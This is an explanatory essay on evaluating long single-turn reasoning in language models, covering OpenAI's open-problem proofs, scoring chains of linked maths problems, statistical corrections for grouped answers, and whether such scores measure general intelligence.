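A result obtained from a single prompt may not come from one continuous chain of thought. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. That is about 8 to 156 times the 128,000-token limit on a response from Anthropic's recent public models. OpenAI's unreleased model may have a higher limit, but the system probably summarized its work along the way, ran several attempts in parallel, or both.

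Marcus (2026) points out in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI did not say whether the model wrote each proof in one go or repeatedly revised it in response to a proof checker. Running a checker only after the model had finished would be consistent with the single-response condition, but showing the model the checker's error messages and letting it try again would give it outside feedback. Marcus also notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training.

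OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt contained just the problem or also a suggested approach. At least one major result did not come from the standard procedure. It is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues suspect the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

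The October release is therefore strong evidence that a system can produce a research result from one prompt without further human help. It is weaker evidence about single-turn reasoning in the strict sense, because the system may have used tools, feedback or several responses.

### Checking the proofs

A problem that nobody has solved has no answer key, so someone has to check the argument itself. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. By 8 October, OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

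Lean verifies the proof of the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. The formal version could leave out a difficult case or define a term too narrowly. Such errors are easy to check for when the statement is short. The zeta function statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch.

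Mathematicians have to read the other manuscripts, which is slow, but confidence in a proof is no substitute. OpenAI at first thought its February proof for First Proof's second problem was probably correct, then changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by others. It also withdrew three manuscripts from the October release within days because of a sign error, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

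Some of the results also depend on each other. The proof for Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other manuscripts cite the one on the zeta function. An error in a result that others use could invalidate several proofs, so the 372 results shouldn't count as 372 independent successes.

### Open problems as a test

Open problems make an impressive demonstration because the model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist. Experts have usually tried them and failed, which gives a rough measure of how hard they are for humans. The answers are also useful in themselves, unlike the answers to a benchmark. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them.

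One drawback of using open problems as a benchmark is that failures are hard to interpret. When a model misses a question on the AIME, the evaluator knows that a solution exists and that a good student could find it. An open problem may need methods nobody has developed yet, or its statement may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. The roughly 3,600 problems without a published result could therefore include some that the model narrowly missed and others that no system could have solved.

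The success rate also depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A list of 4,000 problems probably includes many that a shorter list would leave out, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model had become worse. The rate is still worth having. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, gave the cost of finding the solutions, about $2,000 in tokens, but not the number of other problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as Willison (2026) noticed.

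Partial progress is also hard to score. Proving a special case is progress, but how much depends on the case, and two experts might score it differently. Counting only full solutions avoids this disagreement but treats a major advance on a hard problem as a failure.

Finally, an open problem is hard to reuse, because a later model may remember the solution once it is public. Repeating the whole test is also expensive. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, so 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million if failures used as much computing as successes. An evaluator could still compare two models fairly by giving both the same problems, tools and token budget before publishing any solutions. The next model could then be tested only on the problems that neither had solved, which would tend to be the hardest on the list.

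## Controls and scoring

A model that does badly on linked problems may be unable to solve some of them, or it may be able to solve each one alone but fail when they are linked because there are too many, because it mishandles the links, or because an early mistake carries into later answers. An evaluator can separate these causes by giving the model the same problems in several versions. The same response can score anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the scoring rule.

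### Five versions of the same problems

Take a chain of five problems in which each problem after the first contains a number that depends on the previous answer. The evaluator can present it in five ways:

- Alone. Each problem has its own prompt, with every number filled in.
- Together. One prompt contains all five problems with every number filled in, so no problem needs another's answer.
- Supplied. The prompt contains the links but also gives correct solutions to the earlier problems, and the model solves only the next one. For Problem 4, it reads the solutions to Problems 1 to 3, finds the third answer and applies the link.
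- Linked. One prompt contains the whole chain, and the model solves everything itself.
- Turn by turn. The user sends the linked problems one at a time and doesn't comment on the answers.

The correct answers are the same in every version. The table gives invented results for Problems 2 to 5, the ones with links.

| Version | Right answers (invented) | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
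|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90% | | |
| Together | 85% | −5 points | Load: the model has other problems to deal with |
| Supplied | 80% | −5 points | Dependence: the model has to find and use an earlier answer |
| Linked | 44% | −36 points | Inherited error: the earlier answers are the model's own and may be wrong |
| Turn by turn | 48% | +4 points | Turns: the model gets the same chain in pieces |

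Most of the 36-point drop comes from mistakes carrying over to later problems. Suppose the model gets Problem 1 right 85% of the time and solves each later problem 80% of the time when the answer before it is right. If every mistake makes all the later answers wrong, the model gets Problem 2 right 68% of the time, Problem 3 54%, Problem 4 44% and Problem 5 35%. These four average 50%, which is 30 points below 80%. The other six points need a different explanation, such as earlier mistakes making new ones more likely.

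Those six points could also come from the work of solving the earlier problems, which the model doesn't have to do in the Supplied version. To check, the evaluator can look at the Linked runs in which all the earlier answers were right. If the model then solves the next problem 80% of the time, the earlier work did not lower its accuracy. This comparison should use repeated runs of the same chains, because runs without early mistakes come mostly from easy chains.

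With an open model, the evaluator can instead stop the response after each problem, correct any mistake and let the model continue. The evaluator should correct the reasoning as well as the answer. When Sinha and colleagues edited past answers, the new answers no longer matched the reasoning above them, and this mismatch could itself have affected the model. They tried to fix this by having a program write matching reasoning.

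The problems should also stay in the same order in every version. *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2007) describes an experiment that put the same 15 analogy questions into seven different tests for people. Nine of the questions differed significantly in estimated difficulty between tests. Other studies found that reading questions got harder towards the end of a test, while some unfamiliar types of question got easier with practice.

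When problems share a prompt, one can also reveal the answer to another. Wainer and colleagues give an example in which one question mentions "carbon dioxide (CO2)" and a later one asks for the symbol for carbon dioxide. Such a hint would raise the Together score and hide some of the effect of load.

The full design takes 16 responses per chain: five for Alone, one for Together, four for Supplied, one for Linked and five for Turn by turn. Studies usually run only part of it, which may be because it takes so many responses. *R-HORIZON* compared Alone, Together and Linked for one small model, and no published study appears to include all five.

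### Token budgets

A low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. To prevent this, the evaluator can use results from the Alone version to estimate how many tokens a correct solution needs, then set the limit well above that. Suppose correct solutions to single problems take 6,000 tokens on average, and one in twenty takes more than 15,000 (again, invented numbers). A chain of five then needs about 30,000 tokens on average, so a limit of 32,000 would cut off many responses that were going well, while a limit of 80,000 would cut off very few.

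The estimate tends to be too low because it leaves out hard problems that the model failed and would have needed longer to solve. The evaluator should therefore rerun a sample of chains with a much higher limit. If the scores hardly change, as they did when Pan and colleagues raised the limit for two models in REST, the original limit was high enough.

Models compared in the same table don't always have the same output limit. *R-HORIZON* allowed most models 64,000 tokens but Qwen3-32B only 40,000 and OpenThinker3-7B only 32,000, because those models couldn't write more. Pan and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,000 tokens and other models 8,000, which is about 900 per problem for a group of nine. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a non-reasoning model, beat R1-1.5B on groups of MATH500 problems despite its lower limit, so the limits don't explain that result, but they could distort comparisons between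 models with closer scores.

Even with a generous limit, some responses will be incomplete, and the evaluator should count them separately from wrong ones. Pan and colleagues sorted failures into six types:

- The response reached the token limit.
- The model repeated the same text endlessly.
- The answers were in the wrong format.
- The model skipped a question.
- The model solved a question but left its answer out of the final summary.
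- The reasoning contained a mistake.

If a model gets 40 out of 100 chains right and 30 wrong, abandons 10 partway, and reaches the token limit on 20, its score is 40%. Leaving out the 20 truncated responses would raise the score to 50%, but this would be misleading because the longest responses tend to come from the hardest chains. It is better to report 40% and add that finishing the truncated responses could have raised the score to at most 60%.

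A truncated response may also contain several correct answers. *R-HORIZON* asks for all the answers in a list at the end, so a model that runs out of tokens on the fifth problem never writes the list. Asking the model to state each answer when it reaches it, and again at the end, would keep a record of the answers it reached before the cutoff.

### Four ways to score one response

Suppose the steps in a chain are to compute 7 × 6, subtract 15, multiply by 4, add 32 and halve the result. The model makes one mistake, writing 42 − 15 = 37, and does every other step correctly.

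| Problem | Correct answer | Model's answer | Matches the key? | Right, given the model's previous answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 27 | 37 | No | No |
| 3 | 108 | 148 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 140 | 180 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 70 | 90 | No | Yes |

There are at least four reasonable ways to score this response. The most generous is follow-through credit, where a later answer counts as right if it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Human examiners often give this credit when marking mathematics.

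| Scoring rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | How often the model gets through the whole chain without a wrong answer |
| Last answer only | 0 | How often the model ends up with the right result |
| Share of right answers | 1/5 | How many of the answers a user could rely on |
| Follow-through credit | 4/5 | How reliably the model does each step, whatever value it starts from |

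The scoring rules also give different results over many chains. If a model does each step correctly 90% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it should score 59% under all-or-nothing scoring, 59% on the last answer, 74% on the share of right answers and 90% with follow-through credit. A reader who saw 59% in one paper and 90% in another might think the models were very different.

All-or-nothing scoring suits work in which any mistake spoils the result, but it gives a response with one mistake the same score as a response with five. Scoring only the last answer takes little effort, and it gives credit to a model that makes a mistake and later makes up for it. This rule also makes it easiest for a model to score well by recognising the last problem and filling in the missing number from memory.

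The share of right answers depends heavily on where a mistake falls. One mistake on Problem 5 gives a score of 4/5, while the same kind of mistake on Problem 1 gives 0. Two models that make equally many mistakes can therefore score differently if one tends to make them earlier.

Follow-through credit doesn't have this problem, since one mistake loses one fifth of the marks wherever it occurs. It is close to the step accuracy that Sinha and colleagues report. However, a high score under this rule doesn't mean the model's final answers are useful. In the example, the model scores 80% even though four of its five answers are wrong.

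Comparing the last two rules can reveal shortcuts. Suppose the model had answered 37 to Problem 2 and then 108 to Problem 3. The 108 matches the key but doesn't follow from 37, because 37 × 4 is 148. The model may have corrected its mistake while solving Problem 3 without revising its answer to Problem 2, or it may have memorized the published problem. If this happens often, the evaluator should read some of the responses to find out why.

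Follow-through credit requires the program that generates the problems to contain a working solution to each one that accepts any number the model might carry forward. An ordinary answer key isn't enough because it has only one answer per problem. Most competition problems come with only a published answer, so someone would first have to write the solution as code.

Each problem must also still make sense when the incoming number is wrong. If a problem divides a group of children into pairs, an earlier mistake could produce 17.5 pairs. A wrong number could also give a triangle impossible sides, or make the next calculation much easier because it multiplies by zero. The generator can avoid most such cases by using operations that work for any whole number. Where it can't, the evaluator should report how many answers were left out.

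All four rules score only answers. A model that reaches a right answer through wrong steps gets full credit, so a sample of the reasoning still needs checking wherever it is visible.

### Why linked answers count for less

Sixty chains of five problems produce 300 answers, but these carry less information than answers to 300 separate problems. Once a model gets Problem 2 wrong, its wrong answers to Problems 3, 4 and 5 add little information about its ability.

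Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many of its statistical models assume local independence, which means that once the tester knows a person's ability, their answer to one question gives no further clue about their answer to another. Questions about the same reading passage often break this assumption, because someone who misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. *Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wainer and Kiely, 1987) proposed the name "testlet" for a group of questions that people take together.

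One way to restore independence is to ask only one question per passage. The US military tried this in the 1980s for a computerized version of its aptitude test. The old reading section had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. The developers replaced them with passages of about 120 words and one question each. Wainer and colleagues report that scores on the new questions correlated at only 0.38 with scores on the old ones, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. The new questions were also more closely related to vocabulary, so the change altered what the section measured.

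Removing the links from a chain would be a similar mistake, because the links are part of what the evaluator wants to test. The natural alternative is to keep the chain whole and treat it as a testlet, a group of questions that serves as the unit of measurement. Wainer and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which shows that answers within testlets can depend on each other while the testlets still measure a single ability.

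### The design effect

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information the grouping costs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. ρ is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when a model always gets either everything in a group right or everything wrong. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

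For 300 problems in chains of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the test carries about as much information as 100 independent problems. With ρ = 1, it would carry only as much as 60, one for each chain.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 is realistic for linked problems. If a model does each step correctly 90% of the time and carries every mistake forward, ρ is about 0.6 when the evaluator scores each answer against the key. The 300 problems then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Follow-through credit should lower ρ considerably, because a single mistake no longer causes the later answers to be marked wrong.

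Ignoring the grouping makes results look more precise than they are. If a model gets 60% of the 300 answers right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at the 95% level. If the grouping reduces those answers to the equivalent of 100 independent ones, the margin is 9.6 points. A seven-point lead over a fixed target would exceed the first margin but not the second.

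The effect is large on real benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated margins of error for DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the margin about three times as wide, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

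The simplest correction for chains of equal length is to calculate one score per chain and treat the 60 chain scores as the data. All-or-nothing scoring automatically gives one score per chain. For a margin of error on a more complicated score, evaluators can use software such as *evalci* (2026), which repeatedly draws random samples of whole groups and measures how much the result varies.

With few chains, even these corrections may not be enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions. On small tests with grouped questions, the intervals were too narrow even after correcting for the grouping. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 groups.

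The usual formula also fails when a model gets everything right. If the model solves 30 chains out of 30, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent items, runs from about 89% to 100%. For grouped questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups vary.

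### Reused problems and repeated runs

Treating each chain as one observation still assumes that the chains are independent, and they aren't if they share problems. In *R-HORIZON*'s 500 chains of sixteen MATH500 problems, each of the 257 seed problems appears about 31 times on average. REST's cyclic prompts also share problems.

Using each seed only once would solve the problem, but 257 seeds would make only 16 chains of 16. Another option is a statistical model with separate terms for each seed and each chain. NIST, the US standards institute, tested similar statistical models on results from 22 language models. These statistical models often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods, and they also estimated how hard each question was. NIST used ordinary benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, so the method has not yet been shown to work on linked chains.

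Repeated runs of the same chains make a score more precise, up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of solving each question is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. By the same formula, 32 runs reduce it by about 65%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

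A few runs per chain are still worthwhile, because they show whether a model fails the same chains every time. Miller advises against making the model less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The model may behave differently at the new setting, and a question it used to solve 60% of the time may become one it always solves, which can make the average more uncertain.

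Comparing versions on the same problems helps more. The evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each chain and then average the differences, so that variation in difficulty largely cancels out. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his own formula gives one half.)

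Detecting small effects still takes many chains. If scoring is all-or-nothing, success rates are close to 50%, and scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with 60 chains is about 6.5 points. An evaluator could easily miss a true difference of five points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 400 chains.

### New problems and answer extraction

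A program can easily generate 400 new chains for every evaluation, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore call their running-sum test contamination-free, which is true of the particular questions but not of the format. Models that have trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

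All models in a comparison should get the same new chains, because one random set may be harder than another. The evaluator can publish the chains afterwards so that others can check them, and generate a new set for the next round.

A generator also makes it easier to keep tuning separate from testing. The International Network warns against adjusting prompts or settings on the questions that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For a fixed benchmark, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final test. With a generator, the evaluator can adjust the prompt on one set of chains and generate a new set for the final test, so adjustments don't use up any test questions.

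The grader then has to find the answers in the response. A simple program can look for a marker such as a box around each answer, but models follow the format less reliably as chains grow. *R-HORIZON* compared such a program with GPT-4.1 at extracting answers from R1-7B's responses. The two agreed 96.8% of the time on chains of two and 91.0% of the time on chains of sixteen, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 for all the maths scores. Pan and colleagues found no format errors when they analysed four models on AIME problems, so how often models break the format depends on the models and the prompt.

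A stricter format would make answers easier to extract but might lower the scores. Pan and colleagues avoided asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, because earlier studies had found that such requirements make models perform worse.

A language model can also misread a response, for example by correcting an obvious slip that it should have copied. The International Network recommends comparing automated grading with human judgements on a representative sample. For a chain, the sample should include long responses and responses in which the model changed an earlier answer, because a grader is most likely to misread these.

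### What to report

A score on a linked test means little without the conditions behind it. The International Network's guide covers automated tests in general and asks evaluators to document the model version, its provider, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the number of runs. The provider matters because companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. For a long single-turn test, a report should also include:

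- the model's accuracy on the same problems alone, and the chain score that this accuracy predicts
- the token limit, and how many responses reached it
- the numbers of abandoned, skipped and unreadable answers
- any tools, and whether the system summarized its earlier reasoning
- the scoring rule, and preferably the results under more than one
- the numbers of chains, problems per chain and different seed problems
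- a margin of error that allows for the grouping
- the source of the problems and the date on which they became public, if they did
- the extraction method, and how often it agreed with people

The evaluator should keep the full responses as well, so that somebody else can score them under a different rule.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 27 of 60 new chains of five problems (45%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 58%). The model worked at high effort, without tools and with a limit of 80,000 tokens. It reached the limit on two chains and abandoned one. It solved 88% of the same problems when they were given separately, which predicts a score of about 53% on the chains if all the problems are equally hard. Because 53% lies inside the interval, the evaluator would need more chains to know whether linking the problems lowered the score.

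## Whether the score measures general intelligence

A well-controlled chain score measures how often a model finishes chains of that kind. Many people want to know how intelligent the model is, which is a much broader question. Psychologists have studied the gap between test scores and abilities for more than a century, and their methods help to judge how much a long single-turn test can show.

### Construct validity

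Reasoning ability is a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its designers say it measures. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the original version of the idea, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955, centres on two criteria:

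- Convergent validity. Scores on different tests of the same construct rise and fall together. Models that do well on one set of maths problems should also do well on another.
- Discriminant validity. Scores are less closely related to scores on tests of other constructs. If a maths test ranked models in exactly the same order as a spelling test, it would probably be measuring something other than mathematical ability.

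If a test measures sustained reasoning, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of sustained reasoning than with scores on short factual questions. An evaluator could check this by giving a few dozen models a linked chain, a running sum, a discovery problem and a set of short questions, then calculating the correlations. No published study appears to have done this for long single-turn tests.

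*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes other kinds of evidence. Content validity is whether the tasks cover every important part of the construct, and predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. A chain of AIME problems has little content validity as a test of general reasoning, because it covers only competition maths. It doesn't even cover arithmetic well, because the AIME bans calculators and its problems therefore use numbers that keep the calculations simple. Bean and colleagues point out that scores on such problems don't predict how models handle larger numbers.

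The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the test itself. The same chain score can therefore be good evidence that a model will finish a long calculation but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

Developers of language-model benchmarks often skip this work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard that accepted an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

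These percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers papers only up to 2024, before most of the long single-turn tests appeared.

### Three accounts of general intelligence

Whether a test measures general intelligence depends on what we mean by the term. Three definitions are common in discussions of AI, and each requires a different kind of test.

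The oldest account starts from correlations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across many mental tests, and many psychologists attribute it to a common factor called g. In the simplest model,

score = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

When scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that comes from g. If a chain test had a loading of 0.7, about half the variation in its scores would come from g and the rest from things like careful copying or familiarity with the format. On this account, a single test of any length is a poor measure of general intelligence, and a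 good measure combines many different tests.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Someone who learns a game in an hour shows more of it than someone who needs a year to reach the same level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn whatever people can, as efficiently as they do. A test of intelligence in this sense has to use unfamiliar tasks and record how much experience the test taker needed. A high score on chains of AIME problems would be weak evidence of general intelligence, because models have trained on huge numbers of competition problems.

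Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, whose Starburst game requires players to find the laws of a fictional universe, propose testing reasoning and the ability to solve new problems. They think most people would include both abilities in a definition of intelligence, though they don't offer the two as a complete definition. They reject IQ tests for models because these depend heavily on knowledge and speed, and they consider it absurd that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on an IQ test from Mensa Norway.

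Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault check a test partly against intuition. If a person and a model seem equally intelligent but get different scores, then either the impression or the test is wrong. This is a sensible place to start, but it is a weak check, because a designer who trusts the intuition can keep changing the test until the scores agree with it. They cite the match between Starburst scores and their own intuitions in the game's favour, but other people's intuitions may differ.

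### The argument from a high score

Someone who takes a high score on a long single-turn test as a sign of general intelligence is relying on an argument like this:

1. Necessity. General intelligence requires sustained reasoning.
2. Isolation. The test measures sustained reasoning and little else.
3. Transfer. A model that succeeds on the test can also reason well about unfamiliar tasks.
4. Conclusion. A high score therefore indicates general intelligence.

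Necessity and isolation support only the conclusion that a model that fails the test lacks something general intelligence requires. They don't show that a model that passes is generally intelligent, just as passing an eye test doesn't show that someone can drive, even though driving requires good eyesight. The case for treating a high score as evidence of general intelligence therefore rests almost entirely on transfer.

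A high score on the running sum is weak evidence of general intelligence on its own. A ten-line program could look up and add any number of values without a mistake, so it would beat every language model at this task, and nobody would call it intelligent. It is fair to reply that the test is meant for general-purpose models, but then most of the evidence that a system is general comes from what people already knew about it, not from its score.

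Even on harder tests, a model can score well in ways that may not reflect general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be difficult for AI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC Prize lists 23.5% for Beam 1.0 and 10.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both general-purpose models. The competition used a different set of puzzles, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a tiny model that presumably can't do much else seems to be at least competitive with models that can write programs and essays.

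A high score is more plausibly necessary for general intelligence than sufficient for it, at least loosely. Proving a theorem or finding a fault in a large program takes sustained reasoning, and most people would expect a generally intelligent system to do both. But people do this work with notes, breaks and calculators, while a single-turn test requires all of it in one uninterrupted response. Someone who can't multiply ten large numbers in a row without a mistake can still be a mathematician. A low score therefore shows a weakness but doesn't rule out general intelligence.

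Evaluators can do more about isolation than about the other premises. Bean and colleagues recommend testing side skills, such as following a format, separately and adjusting the score for them. The controls for linked problems adjust for load, dependence and inherited errors, but not for the effect of training on chains. Sustained reasoning also may not be a single ability, since a model's horizon can differ greatly between families of tasks.

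### One ability or several

Transfer is easier to defend if models have one general ability that shows up in everything they do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's aggregate measure of what language models can do, looks like evidence for this because it puts them all on one scale, from 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 161 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

Anyone can combine unrelated scores into an index, so an index alone doesn't show that there is one ability. The evidence would have to come from how well the index predicts a model's results on each separate benchmark.

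Even high correlations would be hard to interpret. In a school with children of all ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Newer language models are likewise better at almost everything, partly because developers train them with more computing power and data and try to improve every skill that customers want. Maths and programming scores could therefore rise together from 2024 to 2026 even if the two skills had little in common. A better test compares models that came out at about the same time and are about equally good overall.

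On such a comparison, the abilities come apart slightly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down by subject for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Overall | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record in maths, but Claude Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch AI's interval is 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has almost the same score. Both intervals extend much further above the score than below it, so part of the uncertainty is probably about the top of the scale and affects all the leading models alike. Overlapping intervals therefore don't mean that the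 order of the models is unknown.

Models with similar scores on the index can perform differently on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards used for people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, in line with their similar index scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee.

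The 17-point gap shows that the index was a poor guide to which of two leading models would do these jobs better. A chain score draws on a much narrower set of tasks than the index, so it is unlikely to be a better guide. The gap doesn't disprove a general factor, however. Choosing two models with the same overall score already removes most of the difference that a general factor could cause, so any remaining difference must come from something else. The tasks also come from a single small employer.

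Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. All these reasons apply to chains of maths problems, which evaluators use because the answers are easy to check and the length is easy to increase.

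### The case for interaction

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The judge can ask about anything and follow up on a suspicious answer, so the machine can't prepare for a fixed set of questions. But the test measures how well a machine passes for a person, which isn't quite the same as intelligence. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away, but doing this in a long chain of reasoning would ruin its score.

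The ARC-AGI tests have also moved towards interaction. In the first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it, then use what it has learned in harder levels.

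In an interactive test, ARC Prize can count a player's actions to measure how efficiently the player turns information from its surroundings into a working strategy. This is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a score for a single answer. A single-turn test can contain a new rule for the model to learn, but the evaluator decides how much evidence to provide, so the score doesn't show how much the model would have needed.

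In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs and found that the models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus learned within six moves how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Breakout.

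A single success can also be misleading. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions, even though its reasoning relied on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

Several models that did well on the static puzzles did badly on the games. The table shows some of the scores that ARC Prize lists.

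| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Among these five models, the static score hardly predicts the interactive one, which looks like strong evidence against transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so it could sustain a difficult argument.

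Models then improved quickly. By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, part of the earlier failure had little to do with learning or reasoning.

### What else an interactive score measures

A score on an interactive test also depends on the software that connects the model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official setup. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

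OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. ARC Prize now reports results with two setups. In its standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses a "provider adapter" with the developer's own memory features.

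| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

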